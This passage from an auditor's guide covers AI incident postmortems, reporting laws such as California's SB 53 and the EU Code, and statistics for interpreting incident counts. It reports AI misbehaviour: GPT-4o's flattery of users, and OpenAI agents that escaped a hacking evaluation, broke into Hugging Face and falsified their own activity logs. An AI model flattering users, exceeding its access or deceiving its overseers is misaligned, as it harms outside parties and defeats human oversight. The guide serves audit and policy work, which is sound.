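Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution. This made sense for users, though it leaves open whether the bug had affected that model. In a status notice of 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic described two faults and listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by the second. In the postmortem eight days later, it described three faults and said only that the compiler bug could have affected Sonnet 4. An auditor who had copied the notice into a report would have needed to correct the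 report.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case shows how much a rollback can establish when one update changes many things. The company released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI doesn't date the first complaints, but says the problem was clear by Sunday. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

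OpenAI's evaluations before the release had generally looked good, as had the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI changed the prompt before it changed the model back, so any improvement on Monday could have come from either step. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version overnight and paying users got it later on 29 April. The two groups had different models for some hours, and giving both models the same test prompts was one way an auditor with both kinds of account could have separated the effects of the two steps.

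The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, but it cannot show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the flattery. To test this, OpenAI would have to train versions that each left out one of the changes, and it reports no such experiment.

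A change log would not have helped an outsider much that weekend. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, and it admits that its release notes included too little detail about the changes.

### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler on X, which xAI blamed on a bad update. The company published its explanation late on Friday 11 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change to the code that feeds the bot had added a set of old instructions to its prompt. According to a full copy of the statement on the page *Groks instructies*, xAI noticed the posts the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change. Grok's account acknowledged the posts that evening,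 as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported.

xAI removed instructions one at a time to find the ones responsible, and named three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The following month the company assured members of Congress that it had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider. xAI describes the tests it normally runs before a release but gives no result for this update, so an outsider cannot tell whether the update passed them or never went through them.

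xAI's explanation omits another update from the same few days that could have caused the change. Over the weekend of 4 July, the company edited Grok's public instructions to tell the bot not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Sources differ slightly on the date. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, quotes a programmer who dated the edit to Monday 7 July, while The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports similar wording in place by 6 July.

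The timing favours xAI's explanation, since the worst posts came within hours of the late-night update. But the public instruction and one of the three old lines are so similar that they may have reinforced each other. Removing the old lines one at a time would not rule this out if the public instruction stayed in place. A proper test would run the same X threads with both sets of instructions, with each set alone, and with neither. xAI did rerun the threads that had triggered the posts to check its fix, but it published no figures.

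The bot's recovery also doesn't show whether the logged update caused the change in behaviour, because xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system around the bot and announced a new system prompt within a few days.

A week later one of the symptoms came back for a different reason. During the failure Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and the name spread online as a joke. When users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the joke. Willison (2025) reproduced xAI's statement of 15 July on this fault and linked to the company's edits to the public prompt. Anyone who saw only the name reappear could have concluded that the first repair had failed.

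### From the first change to the explanation

| Failure | First change | First complaints | Acknowledgement | Repair | Full explanation | Days from first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | 29 April | 29 April | 2 May | 8 |
| Grok posts | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 8 July | Bot off on 8 July | 11 July | 4 |
| Claude infrastructure | 5 August 2025 | Early August | By 9 September | 2–16 September, later on Bedrock | 17 September | 43 |
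| Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | Early March | Partial reply in April | 7–22 April | 23 April | 50 |

OpenAI's acknowledgement was its first short statement, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates to 29 April.

The two failures that were explained quickly were ones anyone could see in a single answer. Anthropic's faults were intermittent, and in both cases the company found early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The subtler failures, for which audits are most needed, may therefore also take the longest to explain. An auditor who finished testing Claude Code on 31 March 2026 would have measured a system with two of the three problems and waited another 23 days for the explanation.

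The count also depends on which change first contributed to the decline. If it was the February change to Claude's thinking, the Claude Code figure is 73 days rather than 50.

### How far to trust a postmortem

A company investigating its own failure has evidence that outsiders lack. It knows which users received which version, and it can rerun old versions or remove one line of a prompt and test the result. Without Anthropic's account, an auditor might have been able to show that Claude Code became forgetful after a long break, but would have had to guess why.

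Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because a bug is less embarrassing than a decision to save money, which many Claude Code users suspected. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's first public replies attributed the trouble to changes it had made for users' benefit and listed in its change log. The log supports this for the effort setting. Users told Nolan or wrote online that they felt "gaslit", and Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said that "a month to get this out is crummy".

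Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open. It told Fortune that demand had strained its infrastructure, but that the faults had specific technical causes and it had documented them fully. It wrote in the postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models".

Whether that sentence is true depends on what it covers. The caching fault was an accident, and nobody at Anthropic seems to have expected the prompt line to do harm. The effort change was deliberate, and the company's tests had indicated a small loss of intelligence. Anthropic can reply that it changed a product setting, not the model, and was trying to give most users a better balance of quality and speed. A user who got worse code might reasonably not care about the difference. An audit can avoid the dispute, because a claim about how well or safely a system behaves can be false whatever the provider intended.

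The outside measurements reported in the press were a weak check. Kennedy's team reported a 47 per cent drop in code quality, and without its method or dates nobody can match that figure to one of the three changes. The security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52 per cent of the coding tasks it gave to Opus 4.7, against 51 per cent for Opus 4.1. That compares two models, so it has little bearing on changes to Claude Code.

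Some parts of a postmortem deserve more trust than others. Admissions that hurt the company are the most believable, such as OpenAI's admission that it had overruled its testers' doubts. Exact dates are useful because outsiders can compare them with other records, as with the two dates for the effort setting. A causal explanation is stronger if the company publishes the results of the experiment behind it. Of the four accounts, only Anthropic's on Claude Code includes such a result, the 3 per cent figure. General denials are the hardest to check, though an auditor monitoring the API that spring could have tested the claim that it was unaffected.

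Omissions are harder to spot, since the company decides which changes to discuss. In a post of 2 May, Willison called OpenAI's first statement on GPT-4o "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). Even a thorough account can leave out a plausible cause, as the Grok and Claude Code cases show. An auditor with access can ask for the complete deployment log for the period, including changes the company ruled out. They can also ask for daily complaint counts for each plan and the raw results of any tests in which engineers removed one change at a time. An auditor without access can still report the company's explanation if the report attributes it to the company and lists the other changes that fit the same dates.

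## What reporting rules put on record and what they leave out

A company can choose whether to publish a postmortem, but laws and codes of practice require it to report some incidents. The rule determines what those records contain. If a rule covers only deaths and injuries, a lack of reports is no evidence that the system never leaked data or deceived its developer.

An auditor therefore reads the rule before the reports, mainly to check how it defines an incident and where it sets the *reporting threshold*, the severity or type of event that a company must report. The auditor also checks the deadline, who receives the report and who may read it.

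As of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counts as an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The paper's working definition includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses help auditors because they can expose a weakness before anyone is hurt, but most of the rules below leave out most of them.

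### Five rules compared

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are modelled on SB 53. The European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. Article 73 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools.

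| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm of specified kinds, and some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
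| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 in the Act as passed |

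New York's law was finalized on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) singles out its 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's. The two states' thresholds are much closer, and their laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely tracks both. The Illinois deadline and recipients in the table come from Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*, which described the bill before the governor signed it in July 2026. Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law was in force in 2026, so an auditor should not expect either state to hold incident reports from that year.

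Article 73 would require reports of some events that the American laws do not cover. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejected older applicants, that could be a serious incident under the Act, because the definition includes breaches of the law that protects fundamental rights. It would be very unlikely to count as one under SB 53. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An auditor has to confirm which date applies to a system before drawing any conclusion from the absence of a report.

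California requires an incident report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. New York requires the same four items. Neither list includes the snapshot or the state of the system layer, so an auditor may be unable to tell from a legally compliant report which version was involved.

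The EU Code requires much more, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. A signatory has to report the timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend it but does not have to. Anthropic had to revise its first account of its 2025 infrastructure faults, so a file containing only the first report could easily be wrong.

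### When the deadline starts to run

The shortest deadline does not always produce the earliest report. Suppose that on 1 June 2027 a model does something that all the rules cover. The developer notices on 10 June and decides on 30 June that the event meets the legal definition.

- The EU Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company becomes aware of it. The report is due on 15 June.
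- California allows 15 days from discovery, so the report is due on 25 June.
- New York allows 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident occurred, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described the law before its final amendment. On that reading the report is due on 3 July.

Under California's rules, a company might also argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has classified the event as one. That would move the deadline to 15 July.

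An auditor should ask the company when the event happened, when staff noticed it and when somebody classified it. The auditor needs these dates to calculate the *disclosure lag*, the time from an event, or from its discovery, to notification or publication. California's law requires the report to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so unless the state asks for more, nobody can use the report alone to calculate the lag from discovery or check whether the company met the 15-day deadline.

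### Who can read the reports

*California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a state portal through which developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially. SB 53 exempts the developers' reports from California's public-records law. The attorney general and Cal OES may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not provide for sharing them with outside auditors. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential.

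In practice the auditor has to get the reports from the developer, which can hand over its own copies. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are worth requesting too, because they could include events too minor to count as critical safety incidents.

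The auditor should also ask whether the developer has opted to follow a federal standard instead. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal rule, even one that doesn't require reports to California, so a developer could comply with the law and have nothing on file with the state. New York's law also allows federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

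The public will see much less. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public, so some of the latter might never be counted. In November 2026 the first annual report was not yet due, so auditors had no official Californian figures to consult.

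Illinois goes further in one respect. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent third party audit them every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general can request the full report.

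### The Hugging Face breach and California's threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and falsified parts of their own activity logs. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

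The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The breach has something in common with three of them.

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | What fits the breach | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | Nothing publicly known | Interference with the weights, and any death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by models that evaded their developer's control | Harm on the required scale: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
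| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | The loss of control | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The falsified logs | Arguably the increase in catastrophic risk |

The first three kinds require physical harm or enormous damage, and nobody has reported either. The deception clause is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury.

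KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, which is one reason the clause might not apply. But the law excludes deception only within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure how well its models could hack. As KQED points out, nobody had told the models to leave the test environment. An evaluation of hacking is not obviously an evaluation of whether a model will deceive its developer, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover the falsified logs.

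That leaves the requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but gives no test for a material increase, and the developer judges first whether there has been one. Snow, as quoted, didn't say which element he thought was missing. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their report on the agents in late August, after the hearing, so the state may not have known about the logs when Snow gave its view. An auditor who cites the state's position should give its date.

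Stricter deadlines elsewhere would probably not have helped. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but their thresholds are so close to California's that they might well not have required a report of this breach either. The EU Code is more likely to apply because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI has signed it. Whether OpenAI filed a report under the Code is not public. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

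### Whether the threshold should be lower

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED after the breach that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The remarks are compatible, since Wiener described SB 53 as a bill the governor would sign.

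A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower scope, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This position is reasonable up to a point. California already has a data breach law for cases such as stolen customer records, and an agency that receives hundreds of routine reports could overlook an important one.

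But the July breach differed from a routine theft from an AI company because the intruder was the company's own model, acting without instructions to attack anyone outside the test. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and argues that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A threshold that leaves out one of the first known cases of its kind looks too high for that purpose.

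A high threshold also makes it hard to check whether companies comply, because a company that has had no reportable incident files nothing, just like one that ignores the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

On 21 August, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". Because of the word "could", the proposal would cover some near misses, and it would almost certainly cover the July breach. It would not cover a model that deceived its own developer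 without touching anyone else's data, and it probably would not cover agents that posted on a public website without permission.

On 18 November California published its own recommendations, which are not yet law. They include expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also records an executive order directing state agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. As described in the announcement, neither law changes what a developer must report.

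The annual review in SB 53 covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. This is narrower than a Newsom spokesperson suggested in telling Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Unless the legislature amends the definition of a critical safety incident, an auditor should expect California's incident records to leave out events like the July breach.

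### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

A developer's internal records can cover far more than the law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to meet its duties under SB 53 and the EU Code, describes an incident response plan with deliberately broad definitions. OpenAI learns of potential incidents through automated monitoring, staff, user complaints, regulators and the press. It first decides whether an event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is, then analyses whether any law requires a report.

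An auditor who asks only for "reported incidents" will see just the events that OpenAI classified as incidents and decided to report. A list of everything it classified as an incident, with its reasons for not reporting each one it left out, would be much more informative. The list would also show how the company interprets vague phrases such as "materially increased".

Even that list might have missed some of the most relevant events before September 2026. In a statement of 5 September, OpenAI explained that it had treated *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, "largely as a research question". It published such findings in system cards and other research, but handled the Hugging Face breach through its conventional process for security incidents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that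 OpenAI had used this distinction to explain why it did not publicly disclose an earlier episode. For that period, an auditor has to search the research publications as well as the incident file.

In the same statement, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that the company had already signed one, the EU Code. The objection is fair for misalignment that leads to a serious breach or serious harm, but weaker for strange behaviour that harms nobody, which is often what a safety auditor most wants to know about.

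On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers "tracking, investigating, and disclosing instances of model misalignment", along with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior". The framework sets out which examples the company will report, how it will disclose them and what each report will include. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe it as a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company, so it should also produce internal records that an auditor can request.

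The scope is much wider than SB 53's, because behaviour can be unexpected or concerning without causing an injury, costing a billion dollars or affecting another company. The first six reports covered behaviour that OpenAI had observed over the previous six months, so it may have disclosed some of it several months after observing it, whereas California allows 15 days for a reportable incident.

OpenAI calls the framework voluntary, so the company decides which cases are concerning enough to report and can change its criteria. SB 53 limits this discretion only partly. It forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its official safety framework, but OpenAI designates a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for that purpose. A misleading statement about catastrophic risk would be unlawful wherever it appeared, but failing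 to report a lesser case of misalignment probably would not be. An auditor should therefore save a dated copy of the criteria and judge each report, and each decision not to publish one, by the version in force at the time.

### What other developers publish

As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Some of them did publish accounts of misuse. Anthropic published reports on attempts to use Claude for malicious purposes and counts of banned accounts. OpenAI had reported regularly since February 2024 on the influence operations and state-affiliated hackers it had removed. Google described attempts to misuse Gemini in a January 2025 report. Meta reported on threats to its social platforms but not on its frontier models, and the institute found no comparable reports from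 xAI.

Misuse reports are incident records, and they can be detailed. But a misuse report describes what outsiders did with the model and usually ends with the company stopping them, so the company has less reason to withhold it than a report about its own model misbehaving. An auditor can learn little from a list of banned accounts about how often a model acts against its developer's wishes.

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. Such disclosures show that a company was willing to report a particular event. Published reporting criteria are more useful for judging what the company left out, because they give an auditor something to compare its disclosures with.

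Developers also exchange some information privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear exactly how the companies use the agreement. An auditor with access could ask for anything a company had sent or received under it.

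China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba to remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. A Chinese provider's incident file could therefore contain many cases of prohibited speech and nothing about an agent that broke into another company's computers. Any difference in length between that file and OpenAI's would mostly reflect different definitions of a reportable incident.

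### Public collections built from news reports

Anyone can search the public collections of AI incidents, which cover companies whether or not they have signed a code or crossed a legal threshold. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which grew out of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. People submit links, mostly to news articles, and editors check them and group those about the same event into a single incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more on automation. Its software searches news articles from around the world for AI-related harm and groups those that seem to describe the same event.

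Both collections depend on journalists noticing an event, so they favour well-known companies and failures that a reader can grasp from a screenshot. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 were public on X, and the press covered them within a day. The caching fault in Claude Code was much harder to see, and journalists could hardly have reported it as a separate event before Anthropic published its postmortem. Failures inside companies, or in countries with little press coverage of AI, are even less likely to appear.

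The AI Incident Database focuses on tangible harm from deployed systems and doesn't track near misses. The OECD's monitor includes "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm, but covers only those that reached the news. News articles rarely specify the model snapshot, how it was accessed or the settings used. An auditor can use an entry as a lead, but usually has to consult the original user, court file or company statement to establish which system was involved.

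The public collections and the official files may share few incidents. California's rule did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach, but the press covered it widely, so a collection built from news could easily include it. A developer might also have told California about a death that no journalist had connected with AI, and neither public collection would contain it.

The EU Code does connect the two kinds of record. Signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. A news story can therefore make a company aware of an incident and start the Code's time limit for reporting it. An auditor who finds such a story can ask the company when it first saw the story and what it did in the days that followed.

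## What a count of incidents can show

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. By early 2026 the OECD's monitor was averaging more than 300 a month. The two collections find and define incidents differently, which probably explains most of the gap between them. The rise from 233 to 362 may reflect more harmful AI systems, greater use of them, or both. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that growing media scrutiny was part of the reason for the rise.

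### The four factors behind a count

The number of reports an auditor should expect over a given period is

expected reports = amount of use × true incident rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting

The true incident rate is the number of incidents per session, request or mile driven, including those that nobody notices. The chance of detection is the share of incidents that somebody recognises. The chance of reporting is the share of recognised incidents that reach the record the auditor is reading. Doubling any one of these, or the amount of use, doubles the expected number of reports, so an auditor cannot tell from the total alone which one changed.

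Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, make a similar argument but treat detection and reporting as one factor. An auditor should separate them because they can fail independently. A doctor may recognise a drug reaction but never report it to the national system, as *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out. A developer may likewise detect an incident but decide that it falls below the legal threshold for reporting.

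Better monitoring can raise an incident count even if the system stays the same. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to search ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour. The judges start with conversations in which the user's mood worsened, which are about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. On a test set labelled by experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than o3, which was better than o1. A company that replaced o1 with GPT-5 as its judge would probably find more incidents in the same conversations.

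The judges also see only conversations whose users allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A search that starts with unhappy users will probably miss some harmful behavior that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

Incident counts are hard to compare across companies because some monitor more closely than others. A developer with thirty published incidents may be monitoring more closely than one with three. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures, warns that its counts "track who publishes" and gives no estimate of how often failures happen.

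Editors' choices also affect public counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. More than a dozen concern Kosovo, because reports of faked election videos led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. Several of those events dated from 2025, so the cluster is not evidence of a wave of incidents that summer. Each entry also adds one to the total, whatever its scale. One is about scammers who used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask for money, and another covers Discord's reported wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users.

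### A worked example

Suppose a provider updates a chatbot and compares the three months before the update with the three months after. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 12 | 30 |
| Sessions | 40 million | 80 million |
| Reports per million sessions | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Chance of detection | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of reporting, once detected | 100% | 100% |
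| True incidents per million sessions | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Reports rose by 150 per cent, but use doubled, so the reported rate per session rose by only 25 per cent. The company had also improved its monitoring, so it detected a larger share of incidents. Dividing each reported rate by the chance of detection gives 0.75 incidents per million sessions both before and after the update, so the update did not make incidents more frequent.

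This conclusion depends heavily on the detection figures. If detection had stayed at 40 per cent, the true rate would have risen to 0.94 per million. A company that wants to explain away an increase therefore has a reason to say its monitoring improved, and the auditor should ask for evidence that it did.

Chance matters as well, because the counts are small. Suppose the reported rate had really been the same in both periods. The second period had two-thirds of the sessions, so it should have had about 28 of the 42 reports. The standard deviation is

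√(42 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 3.1

so 30 is well within the range of chance. With 42 reports in all, an exact test at the usual 5 per cent level would need a split of 7 before and 35 after to detect a rise. That would mean a reported rate two and a half times as high.

An exact 95 per cent interval for the later rate runs from roughly 0.6 to 2.7 times the earlier one, so the rate could have more than doubled or fallen by a third. The calculation assumes that incidents happen independently. If a single fault caused ten of the 30 reports, the uncertainty is greater, so the auditor should count separate faults as well as reports.

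### Media counts compared with mandatory reports

Auditors can rarely check a public count against a fuller record, but California law makes this possible for self-driving cars. Companies that test them on public roads must report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

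The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. The database recorded at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction did not produce a significant correlation, so slow news coverage does not explain the mismatch. The two counts do not cover exactly the same events, because the database also includes events outside California and crashes in which a human was supervising the car. Even so, an auditor with only the media count would have learned very little about when collisions were frequent.

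The number of incidents depends partly on how much the cars are driven. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly level while the cars drove more, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data do not establish that the cars became safer.

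Incidents involving self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to appear in reports. If an auditor counts reports soon after an update, the period after the update can look safer because some reports have yet to arrive. A fairer comparison would count only reports that arrived within a set number of days after the incident, with the same limit for the periods before and after the update.

### What zero reports supports

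A record with no incidents can still set an upper limit on the true rate. Let n be the number of sessions, p the chance that an incident is both detected and reported, and r the true rate per session. If incidents are rare and independent, the chance of receiving no reports is about

e^(−n × r × p)

The auditor looks for the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. That happens when n × r × p is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper limit is

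r = 3 / (n × p)

Suppose a million sessions produce no incident reports. If each incident has a 10 per cent chance of being detected, and every detected incident is reported, the upper limit is 30 incidents per million sessions, so about 30 people could still have been harmed.

| Chance of detection and reporting | Upper limit after a million sessions with no reports | Sessions with no reports needed for a limit of 1 per million |
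|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 per million | 3 million |
| 50% | 6 per million | 6 million |
| 10% | 30 per million | 30 million |
| 1% | 300 per million | 300 million |

If the company knows only that p is between 1 and 10 per cent, the auditor should use 1 per cent. If nobody monitors a route, such as staff's internal use of a model, p may be close to zero, and even a billion sessions without a report would set no useful limit. The sessions also have to resemble the use that the claim covers, so a million short chats are poor evidence about agents that work unsupervised for a day.

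One way to measure detection is to plant realistic test conversations that contain the misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches. Reading a random sample of real sessions would be more representative, but at 0.75 incidents per million, reviewers would have to read about 1.3 million sessions to expect to find one. Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the measured p too high and the resulting limit too low.

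### Estimating the unseen total from two lists

If two parties have looked for incidents separately, auditors can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many both missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a company has recorded 20 incidents and outside researchers have recorded 15, with 5 on both lists. (These numbers are invented too.) Together they know of 30 different incidents. The company found 5 of the researchers' 15, or a third. If it also found a third of all incidents, its 20 cases imply a total of

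20 × 15 / 5 = 60

This formula tends to overestimate when the numbers are small, so statisticians often use Chapman's version:

(20 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (5 + 1) − 1 = 55

So between 25 and 30 incidents would be on neither list. The estimate is very rough because the lists share only five cases, and a standard 95 per cent interval for the total runs from about 38 to 128. The estimate is also sensitive to matching errors. If the auditor failed to recognise one of the shared cases because the two records described it differently, the simple formula would give a total of 75 instead of 60.

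A more serious problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, so that an incident on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose there are 60 incidents, and the company reads the researchers' list and adds four cases it had missed. It now has 24 cases, nine of them shared, and the formula gives 24 × 15 / 9 = 40. The estimated total has fallen by a third, even though the company's list is more complete. Companies that have signed the EU Code have to monitor the press and incident databases, so this kind of copying is likely. The auditor can remove the copied cases only if the company recorded how it first learned of each case.

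Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the researchers deliberately looked for incidents that the company had not published, the lists might share only two cases, and the formula would give 150.

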